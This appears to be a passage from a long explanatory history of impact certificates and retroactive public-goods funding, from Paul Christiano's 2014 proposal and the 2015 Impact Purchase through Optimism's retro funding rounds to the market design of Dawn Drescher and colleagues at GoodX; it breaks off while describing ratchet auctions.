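# From Paul Christiano's certificates of impact to GoodX's Impact Markets

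## Christiano's 2014 proposal and the Impact Purchase of 2015

A certificate of impact, or impact certificate, is a tradable claim to the good that one specified activity did. Whoever did the work issues the certificate and can keep it or sell it to a philanthropist who is glad the work exists. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that robustly advance human interests), proposed the idea to the effective altruism movement in November 2014. Members of the movement use evidence and argument to work out how their money and time can do the most good. In 2015 Christiano and Katja Grace spent several thousand dollars trying the idea out. Their work was the starting point for GoodX, the organisation where Dawn Drescher and colleagues later designed and partly built a market for effective altruism and AI safety projects.

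Much charitable money is given as grants, where a funder reads a plan, predicts its results and pays before the work starts. With a prize, the funder announces a goal and pays whoever reaches it. With a social impact bond, investors finance a social programme at the start, and a funder, usually a government, repays them with a profit if the programme meets agreed targets. In a forum comment on such schemes, Savva Kerdemelidis gives the example of a local government that pays $10,000 for every homeless person housed for at least a year, and saves $100,000 in policing costs and economic harm.

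Prizes and social impact bonds are forms of retroactive funding, which pays for work after it is done, according to how valuable it turned out to be. Both require somebody to choose the goal or target beforehand, whereas certificates would let a funder pay afterwards for good work that nobody had thought to ask for.

### How a certificate works

Altruists ordinarily try to do as much good as possible. In *Certificates of impact*, Christiano (2014) proposes a system whose users try instead to own certificates for as much good as possible, and treat owning the certificate for a deed as equivalent to doing it. If nobody sells their certificates, the two aims coincide and the system changes nothing.

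Someone creates a certificate by declaring it, which Christiano called minting. A line at the end of a blog post or press release naming the certificate and its owner is enough. Buyers should treat a certificate as valuable only if the person or group that performed the activity issued it and no other certificate exists for that activity, since an issuer could otherwise sell the same activity more than once. The protocol cannot enforce either condition. Christiano expected buyers to trust issuers much as grantmakers already do. He left open how ownership would be recorded, suggesting anything from word of mouth to the bitcoin blockchain. Readers of *Certificates of impact* picked up the blockchain option in 2021, when they debated selling certificates as NFTs.

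Under the ownership rule, someone who would spend $100 to do a good deed should be equally willing to pay another person $100 to do it, as long as the purchase includes the whole certificate. Each buyer decides what a certificate is worth based on their own values and beliefs, so it can be very valuable to one philanthropist and worthless to another. Owners can divide a certificate into any fractions and resell them. A team that did something together has to agree on a split, as partners in a profitable business do.

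Christiano's main example was a malaria vaccine. Investors fund the developers, who issue a certificate if the vaccine works and divide it among the investors the way a company distributes profits. The investors then sell the certificate to a philanthropist who cares about malaria. The philanthropist pays what they would have paid to develop the vaccine themselves, but only to the extent that they believe this project caused the vaccine to exist. The investors bear the risk of failure, and the philanthropist judges the project in hindsight instead of predicting which laboratory will succeed.

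Grants and prizes are special cases of the scheme. A grantmaker who pays a charity in advance and receives the whole certificate has made an ordinary grant, while a philanthropist who buys the certificate of someone who worked unpaid has in effect awarded a prize. A funder can also combine the two by buying part of the certificate early at a discount and more of it once the results are known.

The scheme differs from existing philanthropy in allowing resale. A buyer who can resell a certificate commits less money permanently. Resale also lets people earn money by evaluating charity well. Someone who suspects that a certificate is underpriced can investigate, buy it, publish the findings and resell it at a profit. The application Christiano cared most about was research. A research group could employ people in exchange for some of their certificates and later sell these to funding agencies,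 which would no longer have to predict what the research would yield.

### The price of a good deed

Christiano argued that if everyone who values a good, such as progress in cosmology, uses certificates, the equilibrium price of a certificate equals the good's marginal cost. This is the cost of the most expensive unit that anyone still produces. If the price were higher, people would produce more and sell the certificates at a profit, and if it were lower, anyone whose costs exceeded it would do better to stop producing and buy certificates.

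This works only if sellers see selling as a loss. In *Losing a certificate* (2015), Christiano and Grace argued that a seller should treat selling a certificate as if it undid the good the project had done. If sellers follow this rule, a single price can match both the marginal cost of the good and what the marginal donor will pay for it. A seller who felt no loss would sell the certificate for a dollar, and the price would not reflect what good deeds cost.

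Christiano's second, broader argument was that the current pattern of giving is already one way of producing certificates, so adding trade should leave everyone at least as well off and increase the total good. He said he would not rely on this argument alone.

Christiano himself raised the difficulty that funders would pay more for cheap opportunities than they cost. In an invented example, three projects each produce the same amount of good, at costs of $20,000, $60,000 and $100,000, and funders want all three. Each certificate sells for the marginal cost of $100,000, so funders pay $300,000 for work that cost $180,000. The remaining $120,000 passes from people who care about the good to people who happened to have a cheap way of doing it, with $80,000 going to the cheapest project and $40,000 to the middle one.

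Now suppose the $20,000 project would have gone ahead even with no prospect of a buyer. The counterfactual impact of a payment is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it, so the payment for this project has none. The funders have spent $300,000 on two extra units of good, or $150,000 each, though neither cost more than $100,000 to produce.

Christiano's own example was a group of high-energy physicists who would have to go out of their way to avoid doing some cosmology. Cosmology funders would end up paying them for work they would have done anyway, and the earliest adopters of the system would suffer most from this. He replied that the physicists might never write up their results in a form cosmologists could use, because their own colleagues wouldn't respect them for it, and that a payment could then do a great deal of good. He guessed that altruists miss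 many such easy opportunities, and that taking them matters more than the payments for work that would have happened anyway. He may be right, but the theory can't settle the question, because the answer depends on how often the $20,000 project would not have happened without the payment.

*The Case for Impact Purchase*, a later essay, gives funders a different reason to pay for past work. It argues that anyone with impact to sell has recently done something valuable and is therefore likely to do so again, so funders should give them money with no strings attached. This is a sensible way to pick people, but it again requires funders to predict what those people will do next.

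### The Impact Purchase

Christiano and Grace announced early in 2015 that they would spend $10,000 over the year on completed projects, in ten rounds of $1,000. This was a small sum even within their own circle. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that her research project had received two ordinary grants that summer, totaling $58,010.

Applicants described something good they had done and named an asking price, the least money that would compensate them for undoing its humanitarian impact. The buyers bought at most half of any project. They set prices through a reverse auction, described in *The (reverse) auction* (2015), in which they started with a very high offer per unit of impact and lowered it until expected spending matched the budget. The asking price affected whether a seller sold but not how much the seller received, so nobody could gain by exaggerating it.

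In *Projections vs. Evaluations* (2015), the pair argued for buying finished work because judging a completed project takes less effort than predicting a future one, funders no longer have to monitor whether recipients are following a plan, and people are rewarded for performance instead of fundraising. Their essay *Why certificates?* (2015) compares the arrangement to buying a car instead of a share in a car manufacturer. Ben Kuhn, who sold them part of a blog post in the first round, compared it to buying shirts. A shopper chooses a shirt from the rack, whereas a philanthropist usually pays somebody who promises to make one. Kuhn explained that when people buy finished shirts, a tailor who runs out of cloth bears the loss, and the shopper can see what is on offer. Seeing the finished product matters more in philanthropy, where results are much harder to predict than shirts.

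Christiano and Grace acknowledged that somebody must pay for a project before it has any results to sell. They suggested that small projects could grow gradually by building on their successes, or that the people doing the work or interested philanthropists could finance it.

The first round drew eight submissions. Besides Kuhn's review of the evidence on donation matching, people submitted teaching a course, mentoring effective altruists, translations into Portuguese, a comparison of caffeine with the stimulant modafinil, a chapter of a doctoral thesis and a $100 donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. Oliver Habryka submitted his work organising parties to mark the end of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction popular in the movement. Christiano and Grace bought half of Kuhn's review for $600 and 3% of Habryka's contribution for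 $400.

*Impact purchase first round results* (2015) gives their estimates of the donations stimulated by Kuhn's post and the parties. Effective altruists and related groups moved about $500,000 a year through donation matching. A full understanding of the subject might add $6,000 a year, and Kuhn's post supplied perhaps a thirtieth of that understanding, with benefits lasting three years, which comes to $600 of extra donations. For the parties, they multiplied 1,300 guests by $15 of stimulated donations each, credited Habryka with a quarter, and rounded up to $5,000. They used these estimates only to compare projects with one another. From the sale, they inferred a price of $1,200 for the whole of an investigation as good as Kuhn's, double the donations they estimated it would stimulate.

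In round 2, Christiano and Grace received twelve submissions and made one purchase. They paid $1,000 for a seventieth of Ryan Carey and Brayden McLean's work founding and running the effective altruism group in Melbourne during 2013, which implies a price of $70,000 for the whole. In round 3, they resold $700 worth of their earlier purchases to two outsiders, Owen Cotton-Barratt and a forum member who goes by Larks, and added the proceeds to that round's $1,000.

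| Round | Buyer | What they bought | Paid | Implied price of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Christiano and Grace | 1/2 of Kuhn's review | $600 | $1,200 |
| 1 | Christiano and Grace | 3% of Habryka's party organising | $400 | about $13,300 |
| 2 | Christiano and Grace | 1/70 of EA Melbourne | $1,000 | $70,000 |
| 3 | Christiano and Grace | 1/70 of EA Melbourne | $1,700 | $119,000 |
| 3 | Cotton-Barratt | 0.4% of EA Melbourne | $200 | $50,000 |
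| 3 | Cotton-Barratt | 1/3 of Kuhn's review, from Christiano and Grace | $400 | $1,200 |
| 3 | Larks | 9.9% of the party organising, from Habryka and from Christiano and Grace | $1,000 | about $10,100 |

So certificates were resold, in one case at the original price and in the other at a loss. The EA Melbourne rows are less encouraging because the prices varied widely. In a single round, one buyer valued the group's founding at $50,000 and another paid at a rate that valued it at $119,000. About a month earlier, the rate had been $70,000. With three buyers and a few thousand dollars, the market was too small for the price to settle.

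Rounds 4 and 5 followed. The organisers' summary, *Rounds 1 – 5* (2015), lists translation among the work they bought. None of the first three rounds included any, so they must have bought it in round 4 or 5. By mid-December they had distributed $5,000. In *Final Round of the Impact Purchase*, Christiano (2015) announced that they would spend the other $5,000 in one simplified round that month. Sellers would send one sentence, an optional link and a price, and some haggling might follow. He wanted to save time, and few new people were applying unless the organisers sought them out.

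### What proved hard

From the start, Christiano and Grace struggled to make meaningfully accurate evaluations quickly enough to justify the effort for such small purchases. One applicant had led ninety minutes of computer science activities for 25 children aged five to seven. To compare this with movement-building, the evaluators imagined repeating the session two million times, enough for every American child in one school year to attend about ten. They guessed that all these sessions together would be worth one hundred-thousandth of a trillion-dollar research grant, then divided by two million to get $5 for the original session. They asked readers not to take the figure too seriously.

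The buyers expected pricing to get easier with experience. A shopper can judge the price of a bottle of ketchup by comparing it with similar bottles, and blog posts they had already priced would help them price the next one in the same way. This is plausible, but it requires many similar projects, and the submissions varied widely. The buyers also cared most about future generations and discounted donations to GiveDirectly by at least a factor of five, which all but ruled out work on global poverty.

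Dividing credit was harder because the problem was conceptual. One commenter on the announcement recalled several moments when a single person had probably kept Harvard's effective altruism group alive. If each of those people sold their impact at the value that would be lost by undoing it, each could charge for the entire group. Christiano replied that a buyer could go through the contributions in sequence, discounting the early ones by the chance that the project would have fizzled, so that the shares add up to one. He and Grace first planned to avoid collaborative projects, but then found that almost every project was a step in somebody else's. From round 2 they let people sell any contribution but priced the pieces low. They compared this to buying a cake for $10 while offering just $3 to whoever did the baking and $2 to whoever supplied the ingredients.

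In October 2019 Christiano returned to this problem with a proposal he called altruistic equity allocation. A charity would treat its total impact as a stock of shares and offer donors new ones at a stated valuation. A donor who gave $500,000 to a charity that valued itself at $100 million would receive 0.5/100.5 of its impact, just under half a percent. The founders, employees and earlier donors would then hold slightly smaller shares of what is hopefully a larger total. Unlike a certificate, which covers one specified activity, this equity would cover a whole organisation, possibly including all its future work. Christiano thought an experiment with it would probably fail but would be worth running for the information.

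A reader asked whether someone who had bought a $1 lottery ticket for charity, with an expected value of $2, could sell the good deed for $2 after the ticket lost. Christiano said he would pay nothing, which was the ticket's ex post value (judged with hindsight), rather than the $2 it was worth ex ante (before the draw). This rule is simple and spares the buyer arguments about what the seller should have expected, but the buyer would also pay in full for a reckless gamble that happened to succeed.

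The Impact Purchase could not have shown much about whether certificates bring about more good. Another commenter pointed out that the awards were too small to make anyone start a project, so the money would go to work that was happening anyway. Christiano agreed that this was mostly true, since he and Grace were buying work from 2014. In December a reader argued that if the scheme makes each project 10% more likely, the buyers should pay 10% of its value. Christiano replied only that he disagreed with the word "should".

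Kuhn had already given the better answer, which was that Christiano and Grace were really buying an incentive for him to do more work they would want to buy. In his view, the certificate was there to stop him from selling more than 100% of that work. He told readers to think of the half-sold post as only half as much of a good deed as before, but conceded that they might go on giving him nearly all the credit. Paying the full price makes sense if the purchase is an incentive, because a reward of $100 will not tempt someone who could do $1,000 worth of good at a cost of $500. But the incentive lasts only as long as people expect buyers to come back. Kuhn wrote that if the pair stopped at the end of the year and nobody took over, nobody would much care that they had once bought half of his post.

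### An advance for alignment researchers

Christiano used certificates again in AI alignment, a field he knew well. In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) offered about $120,000 that year to independent researchers, typically at $10,000 a month, for work on questions such as how to train an AI system to give its overseer the information needed to evaluate it. Researchers would receive the money up front, as with any grant, and could later choose to treat it as an advance on certificates of impact.

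The document gives the example of a researcher called Alice, who receives $60,000 for six months. At the end, Christiano estimates that, in hindsight, he would have been willing to pay $300,000 for her output. Alice doesn't have to decide whether to sell any of the credit until she sees this estimate. She sells 30% (the limit was 50%) for $90,000 and continues for another six months. She then counts herself responsible for 70% of the good her first six months did, and the funder for 30%. If the estimate had been $100,000, she might have declined to sell, and the first payment would have remained an ordinary grant with no formal split of credit.

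This solves the problem that the Impact Purchase had left open, since Alice can buy her cloth before she has a shirt to sell. But it brings back the prediction that Christiano and Grace had wanted to avoid, because Christiano still had to choose whom to fund at the start. He said he would favour areas he already understood. In an earlier round, he had awarded $10,000 to the researcher Ryan Carey. Two years before, when Carey and McLean sold their first seventieth of EA Melbourne, Carey had thanked the buyers and said the money would help with studying machine learning.

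## How effective altruists and crypto developers took up retroactive funding

By April 2020 the Impact Purchase had been over for more than four years and its website was inactive. That month Linda Linsefors, who organised events on AI safety, argued in *The Case for Impact Purchase* for bringing the idea back alongside grants. Her main complaint about grants was the wait, which could be a few months until the next round opened and about two more for a decision. She usually started a project within a few weeks of having a plan, and sometimes before she had one.

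Linsefors had also found grantmakers' feedback almost worthless. One turned her down because she had no budget, another because she wanted $5,000 and the minimum was $10,000, and others because her project involved the EA Hotel, which funders were perpetually undecided about. None of them evaluated the project itself. She ran two successful events in 2019 but planned to repeat only one in 2020, because the other was mostly for students who couldn't pay much. If someone bought finished work, she could try several projects, get paid for those that succeeded and learn from the rest.

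Linsefors accepted that grants should continue for people who need money at the start or can't afford to go unpaid. A commenter, G Gordon Worley III, suggested paying perhaps 20% of a project's value in advance and the rest on completion. Linsefors replied that this would again make people wait for a committee's decision. She preferred a grant for unavoidable costs, which might be zero, and a bonus if the project went well.

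Eleven days after publishing the essay, she wrote that she had changed her mind "quite a bit". She thought that living from one purchase to the next would be like "publish or perish" in academia. She also thought that the projects with the greatest potential are often risky and will probably achieve little, so their organisers would usually earn nothing. Investors could take on that risk and profit from the few great successes, but she doubted that such investors would appear. She also asked how applying to an investor would differ from applying for a grant. It may not differ much for the applicant, but the philanthropist benefits more, because an investor who chooses badly loses their own money.

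### Gwern's ratchet auction

The next attempt to find such investors drew on cryptocurrency. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so no single party controls it. A non-fungible token, or NFT, is a unique entry on a blockchain that can record who owns something, such as a digital artwork. In May 2021 Noora Health, which runs educational programmes for mothers of newborns in South Asia, auctioned an NFT to raise money. The investor Paul Graham bought it for 1,337 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, then worth about $5.23 million. Graham was paying for future work, unlike the buyer of a certificate of impact.

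Readers then returned to Christiano's 2014 post, *Certificates of impact*, to discuss selling certificates as NFTs. The writer Gwern Branwen proposed a ratchet auction, in which anyone may buy a certificate at any time by paying more than its last price, and the current owner can't refuse. The owner gets back what they paid, and the rest goes to the person who did the work.

Gwern's example was a certificate for one of Christiano's blog posts. The first buyer pays Christiano 1 ETH. A second buyer thinks the post is worth more and pays 1.1 ETH, of which 1 ETH goes to the first buyer and 0.1 ETH to Christiano. Graham then pays 10 ETH, of which 1.1 ETH goes to the second buyer and 8.9 ETH to Christiano. Christiano has now received 10 ETH in total, and both earlier buyers have their money back. If nobody bids higher, Graham keeps the certificate and the prestige of having paid for the post.

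Ryan Carey, who had sold part of EA Melbourne to Christiano and Grace, preferred Christiano's original version. He called it the "capitalist" model because the reseller keeps the profit. Talent scouts, even those who aren't altruists, could then use their profits to back more people. Under the ratchet, a scout can at best recover the purchase price.

Carey's other objection was that a ratcheted price can't fall in response to new information. Suppose an activity has equal chances of turning out to be worth $0 or $2, so people initially value its certificate at $1. If someone then discovers that it was worthless, the price can't drop. Buyers who foresee this might never offer $1, and the price would then be only a lower bound on what people thought the work was worth.

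Gwern replied that prices would adjust through new certificates, because people would stop buying them for an activity that proved worthless. An old certificate's price is a poor guide to the value of new work, since preventing iodine deficiency twenty years ago may have been very valuable while doing more of it today is worth almost nothing. Carey agreed that this partly answers the objection for activities that people repeat, but it doesn't help much with a one-off piece of research.

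Gwern worried most about speculation. If resellers can profit, they may buy whatever they expect others to buy, and the best advertisers will earn the most. Gwern saw no fact about the world that would eventually expose an overpriced certificate. Christiano had answered a similar worry earlier under the same post. He said that a body such as the US National Science Foundation could buy research certificates because it valued the research, and then keep them. Investors would then try to predict what that final buyer would pay.

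This answer works only if a final buyer exists and judges carefully, so Gwern's fear was reasonable in a market that had no such buyer. But the ratchet also removes the profit motive for financing a project. It can pay people for finished work, but it does not solve Linsefors's problem of the risky project. Drescher and colleagues later used a ratchet auction at GoodX.

### Optimism's retroactive rewards

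In July 2021 the developers of Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, published a proposal for "retroactive public goods funding" in collaboration with Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder. *Retroactive Funding* (Owocki, 2026) describes Buterin's premise that people find it easier to agree on what was useful than to predict what will be useful. The proposal called for a "results oracle", an organisation whose members would vote on which completed projects to reward.

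Projects that needed money earlier could issue project tokens to their first contributors or sell them to backers. The oracle would reward a project by offering to buy its tokens at a stated price. If the oracle valued a whole project at $5 million, for example, someone with a tenth of the tokens could sell them for $500,000. Matuschak notes in *Retroactive public goods funding* that this creates a prediction market, since anyone who expects the oracle to raise its price will pay more for a token now.

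A project token resembles a resalable certificate in that an early backer takes the risk and a retro funder, who rewards finished work, judges the result. But a project token is only a claim on a future payment, and its holder, unlike Christiano's ideal seller, doesn't have to care about the good the project does. The similarity doesn't show that one idea came from the other. Buterin's account of the first round, *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021), mentions neither Christiano nor certificates.

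That round took place in October 2021 and gave $1 million to 58 projects, chosen from 106 nominations. Experts called badge holders voted on the projects. Buterin counts 22 of them in his review, but 24 in his September 2022 essay, excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Optimism*. The badge holders used quadratic voting, where a vote counts as the square root of the credits spent on it, so 100 credits give a project 10 units of support and 25 credits give it 5. Each project's reward was proportional to its total support.

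Buterin judged the round a success and thought the winners somewhat better than those in a comparable round at Gitcoin, where a wider public funds projects partly for their promise. He suggested that the badge holders may have been more skilled than the wider public, or that quality may be easier to judge afterwards, which is the premise of retroactive funding. The comparison is weak evidence for that premise because it can't separate the two explanations.

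He also thought the gap between projects was too small, since the top project received exactly three times as much as the 25th. He suggested squaring each project's total, which would have given the top project nine times as much. He also pointed out that every major winner was a technology project, although the rules allowed others. Almost none of the badge holders could have judged ethereum.cn, a site that translates technical articles into Chinese, because that required knowing the language, the technology and the Chinese Ethereum community. Adding voters from more places would help, but each project would still have only a handful of voters who understood it.

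The badge holders disagreed about whether to favour projects that still needed money. Buterin gave the example of a young developer choosing between a safe $100,000 job and unpaid work on a public good. A developer who chooses the unpaid work has a 50% chance of a retroactive reward and a 30% chance of succeeding some other way. If the two are independent, the chance of getting neither is 35%. If rewards go only to people who haven't otherwise succeeded, it falls to 20%, which makes the unpaid work less frightening. An investor with small stakes in many projects wouldn't care about the difference. Buterin favoured giving a little weight to need but judging projects mainly by their effects.

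Optimism intended its rewards to support a market in project tokens, but Buterin ended his review by asking when the first angel investor focused on them would appear. In the 2022 essay, he described how such a market could corrupt the voting. Badge holders could buy a project's tokens and then vote to reward it, or trade on a decision before announcing it. Because people can trade tokens anonymously, he thought the best protection was many more voters, each with less power.

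### Later rounds and the 2026 pause

The programme's second round, in early 2023, distributed 10 million OP, Optimism's own currency, to 195 recipients in proportion to their average vote. The third, later that year, grew to 501 recipients and had 145 badge holders. Organisers took the median vote for each project that at least 17 people had voted on.

Cuesta Cañada (2024), in *RetroPGF 3*, reports that the scale overwhelmed the voters. There were 1,594 applicants, and reviewers excluded 967 of them for spam and other rule violations. Applicants reported their own impact, often using figures nobody could compare or verify. Many feared missing the 17-vote threshold and lobbied the badge holders, who in a small poll reported receiving more than 15 private messages each. Rewards were still fairly even. A recipient in the top 1% got about 300,000 OP, and the median recipient got 45,000. The largest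 award, 660,000 OP, went to a group of over 100 full-time contributors, or about 6,000 OP per person, while the 112 people who applied as individuals received an average of 15,000.

Christiano and Grace had struggled to compare twelve submissions. Optimism's voters had hundreds, so the advantage of judging work afterwards was easily lost.

*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which the Optimism Foundation partly funded, shows how two voters could exploit the square roots in the first round's voting rules. Suppose each voter has 100 credits and cares about a different project. If each spends all their credits on their favourite, each project gets √100, or 10, units of support. If they collude and each splits their credits equally between the two projects, each project gets √50 + √50, or about 14.1 units, which is 41% more.

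The median in the third round ignored anyone who gave a project nothing, so opponents could also lower a project's median by giving it a tiny amount instead. If five voters give a project 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens, the median is 30. Two opponents who each add a vote of almost zero reduce it to 20. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) found that voters could gain by misreporting their preferences under all four of the rules used in the first four rounds, which by the paper's count distributed over $100 million. It recommends a modified median that removes this incentive when there are more than two projects. Both teams measured the weaknesses with simulated votes, so their work doesn't establish how often real badge holders cheated.

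A better voting rule would divide the money more fairly, but there is little evidence on whether the programme achieved its purpose of getting people to do more useful work. Open Source Observer, which analyses data on the funded projects, found that most of those running on blockchains became more active after the third round. Activity was also rising across similar networks, so the effect of the rewards was hard to isolate. More than 50 projects made their code public to apply for the fourth round, in 2024. This was a clear response to an incentive, but it came from an entry requirement and may not have lasted.

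The fifth round returned to a smaller scale. Cervone reports in *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)* that it gave 8 million OP to 79 of about 130 applicants. Voters could now specialise in categories, much as Buterin had suggested in 2021. In July 2025, Optimism approved up to 1.35 million OP for another set of rewards.

In January 2026, Optimism announced in *Season 9* that it was pausing the programme for at least twelve months to concentrate on its core software and on business customers. It said it might put the roughly 775 million OP reserved for future rewards to other uses. Later that year, the Optimism Foundation announced in *Governance Update #12* that it was indefinitely pausing the Citizens' House, which voted on the rewards, citing low and falling participation. Kuhn had warned in 2015 that this kind of incentive lasts only while people expect the buyers to come back, and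 Optimism's large reserve did not guarantee that they would.

Other crypto projects, including Filecoin and Celo, have adopted retroactive funding. Owocki calls it the most widely adopted new mechanism for funding public goods, but lists three unsolved problems: a bias towards established projects, the quality of evaluation, and the delay before anyone gets paid.

### Hypercerts

Protocol Labs, the company that created Filecoin, developed hypercerts to make clear what each impact certificate covers. Hypercerts are a standard format for these certificates on a blockchain. Each one records who did what work and when, the kind of impact claimed and the period it covers, and the rights the owner receives. With these details, a funder could buy the certificate for a group's work in one year without buying the next year's, and could look for other certificates that overlap with it. Owners can also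 divide a hypercert into fractions. The blockchain preserves the claim, but somebody still has to check that the work happened and decide what it was worth.

### Alexander's market designs and the Manifund test

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and gives grants to projects his readers propose, wanted to fund a round of these projects through an impact market. His 2022 analysis, *Impact Markets*, refers readers to Christiano and Buterin for the theory and works through the practical choices. In his main example, a project to end malaria in Senegal costs $1 million and would be worth $5 million if it worked. Investors pay the $1 million, and a retro funder buys the result for up to $5 million.

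Alexander used a second calculation to show what the investors contribute. In it, a quarter of malaria charities succeed, and each needs $1 million. A foundation that can't tell them apart must spend $4 million per success. An investor who picks winners half the time needs only $2 million per success. At any price between $2 million and $4 million, the investor makes a profit and the foundation saves money. But if everyone already knows which project is good, this gain disappears. The first investor to buy the shares for $1 million can resell them for nearly $5 million without contributing any judgment.

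Founders could capture that profit instead by auctioning their shares, but then donations might make them rich. Alexander mentions an AI safety researcher who earns an ordinary six-figure salary for work that foundations might value at $10 million a year. A successful market could make the same work more than ten times as expensive, which is Christiano's problem of cheap good deeds applied to salaries.

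One compromise was to let investors compete by accepting a smaller share. If one investor offered the malaria project its $1 million for 25% of the shares and another accepted 21%, the second would win and later receive $1.05 million. The founder would keep the other 79% as moral credit, which funders would agree not to buy. Alexander called this a hack, since the founder would have little reason to bargain for shares that nobody would buy.

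He was more confident about how to raise the money. A project would sell many small shares, and nobody would pay until investors had promised enough to cover the whole cost. Otherwise someone might put $400,000 towards a $500,000 medicine factory that never gets built. He also warned that if investors spend $10 million on projects competing for a fixed prize fund of $1 million, they lose 90% of their money on average, however good the projects are. A retro funder large enough to buy everything worthwhile would avoid this, but investors would then depend on that funder's tastes staying the same.

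A lawyer told him that the certificates would count as unregistered securities in the United States. A market could probably sell them legally to accredited investors, roughly people earning over $200,000 a year, but purchases would not be tax-deductible.

The ethical problem was harder to deal with. A $1 million malaria treatment might have a 75% chance of doing $5 million worth of good and a 25% chance of doing $100 million worth of harm. On average it does more than $20 million of harm, but an investor can still expect to receive $3.75 million, because a retro funder pays for the success and nobody can make the investor pay for the disaster. Retro funders could refuse to reward projects that had risked serious harm, as Linsefors had also proposed. They would then have to work out what could have gone wrong, and would lose some of the simplicity of judging only results.

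Alexander tested the idea with Manifund, a charitable funding platform connected to the prediction market site Manifold. He promised at least $20,000 for successful forecasting projects, and investors funded 18 projects. Five judges evaluated the work, and Astral Codex Ten published the results in October 2023. The guaranteed minimum came to about $1,100 per project, close to what Christiano and Grace had spent on a typical purchase, but this time investors had paid for the work before anyone knew how it would turn out.

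Manifund's team concluded that projects needed more feedback and support, and that judges should evaluate them more often. It also wanted to let people who weren't accredited investors trade with Manifold's play money or with funds reserved for charity. It planned a larger round with Alexander's grants at the end of the year and another for projects in the Manifold community. It was also considering an essay contest with the newsletter ChinaTalk.

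## How Drescher and colleagues turned certificates into a market design

In the summer of 2021 Dawn Drescher, a software engineer in Switzerland, proposed trading impact certificates on a blockchain. Drescher complained that nobody can resell a donation. By a rough guess, Drescher's giving had become about a hundred times as effective between 2012 and 2015, but the money from the early years was gone. Someone who learns as much about a company can sell its shares in seconds. Drescher also thought that large funders keep money in ordinary companies because they couldn't get it back from a charity, and that people who spot a good charity early earn nothing for it.

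Drescher had already tried a simpler version, in which a Google document set out the terms of a certificate, a spreadsheet listed who owned the shares, and buyers paid by bank transfer. Anyone who doubted the list could check the version history. A blockchain could do the same job cheaply, since creating tokens cost a few cents and opening a market for them cost $100 to $200.

The proposal described three kinds of shares. A charity could issue shares in its own impact, much as in Christiano's altruistic equity. A small team could issue shares in one project, such as Ajeya Cotra's research on when transformative AI might arrive, and these came closest to Christiano's certificates. Someone could also issue shares in a whole field, such as AI safety, and donate them to the organisations working in it. The shares each organisation held would then rise in value when the others succeeded, which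 might encourage the organisations to help one another.

Securities law was a serious obstacle. In the United States, a contract generally counts as a security if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect a profit from the efforts of others. Drescher concluded that a charity would probably have to register its shares, which could take a year or more, and that a mistake could at worst lead to a prison sentence. The budget for legal advice was about $4,000. Shares in a field looked safest because the issuer would give them away.

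Drescher also doubted that the project was worth doing. Having come to expect transformative AI much sooner, Drescher had just dropped another project because it wasn't urgent enough, and hardly anyone said that a lack of liquidity was holding back AI safety research. The worry was fair, because new researchers need money to live on, and resale helps donors who already own certificates. The later design addressed this by focusing on how new projects get their first funding.

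### Roles and rules

Dony Christie, Matt Brooks and Kenny Bambridge joined the work, and in March 2022 the group published *Toward Impact Markets*, which Drescher later revised. Drescher thanked Grace and Christiano for "the initial inspiration" and promised 1% of the essay's impact to each person who had helped.

An impact market in this design has three main roles. Suppose some organisers want to hold a conference that costs $10,000. As the issuers, they write a certificate for it. A seed investor pays the $10,000 in return for a share of the certificate. If the conference goes well, a retro funder buys shares from everyone who holds them.

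Christiano's malaria vaccine example involved the same three parties, but he said little about the final buyer's duties to the others. Drescher and colleagues said that retro funders should explain what they value, take calls from founders who are unsure whether a project would qualify, and speak up when investors are funding something the retro funders would never buy. Retro funders should also commit a budget and, if they have to stop, give a few years' notice. The notice period sensibly addresses Kuhn's worry about buyers who don't come back.

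The certificate itself became a contract that records who owns what share of a project's impact. Drescher drafted four rules for it with Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the outside buyers in the Impact Purchase:

1. The certificate should be as clear and concrete as possible.
2. Only the people who hold legal rights in whatever produced the impact should issue it, and they should do so together.
3. An owner should be able to "consume" it, which permanently takes it off the market.
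4. It should work without changes to existing financial markets.

They compared a certificate to a bottle of wine. Workers, landowners and insects all contribute to wine, but everyone credits the winery, because the others have given up their claims by contract or by custom. Bottling the wine is like issuing a certificate, and drinking it is like consuming one.

Christiano had also wanted one certificate per activity, issued by whoever did the work. The second rule adds a test of who that is, which works well for a research paper with named authors but less well for influence. In one of the essay's examples, Eve hands out 1,000 vegan leaflets and sells 90% of the impact. Some of her readers may become vegans, hand out leaflets themselves and sell certificates for that. Eve keeps 10% to compensate them, but nobody can say whether that is enough. This is the Harvard problem from the Impact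 Purchase, and the rule avoids it mainly by steering people towards projects where it doesn't arise. *Toward Impact Markets* also warns against certificates for a whole active organisation, since nobody knows what it will do over the coming decades. Charity shares, which Drescher had proposed the year before, were left for a later stage.

Drescher and colleagues departed furthest from Christiano on what a certificate means. They dropped his request that buyers treat owning one as equivalent to doing the deed and that sellers feel a sale as a loss. To them, a certificate needed no deeper meaning than any other contract, and Drescher later described it as a right to retroactive funding. A founder who sold the whole certificate could still take credit for the work, as a company's founder can after selling the company.

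This is easier to ask of people, but Christiano's argument about prices depended on sellers minding the loss, so the new design needed another way to set a price. In the essay's example, a retro funder offers $1,000 for progress on a research problem, then $10,000, and gets nothing useful either time. An offer of $100,000 brings in several good submissions. Each might earn $30,000, even if experts later conclude that it was worth billions. A price found this way shows what it took to get the work done but is a poor guide to how much good the work did. If funders bargain hard, this method also limits the overpayment for cheap good deeds that had troubled Christiano.

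### Ordinary shares or a ratchet

The group considered two ways to trade. One was ordinary shares, where founders sell part of a certificate to investors, give some to colleagues, and keep the rest until the project has proved itself. Drescher guessed that a team might keep 10–30% until then. Founders have to judge when to sell, and prices can rise or fall.

The alternative was a version of Gwern's ratchet auction in which the issuer receives a chosen percentage of each price increase instead of all of it. Suppose the issuer's share is 1%, and an investor buys a certificate for $10,000 before somebody else buys it for $11,000. The issuer receives $10 of the $1,000 profit and the investor keeps $990.

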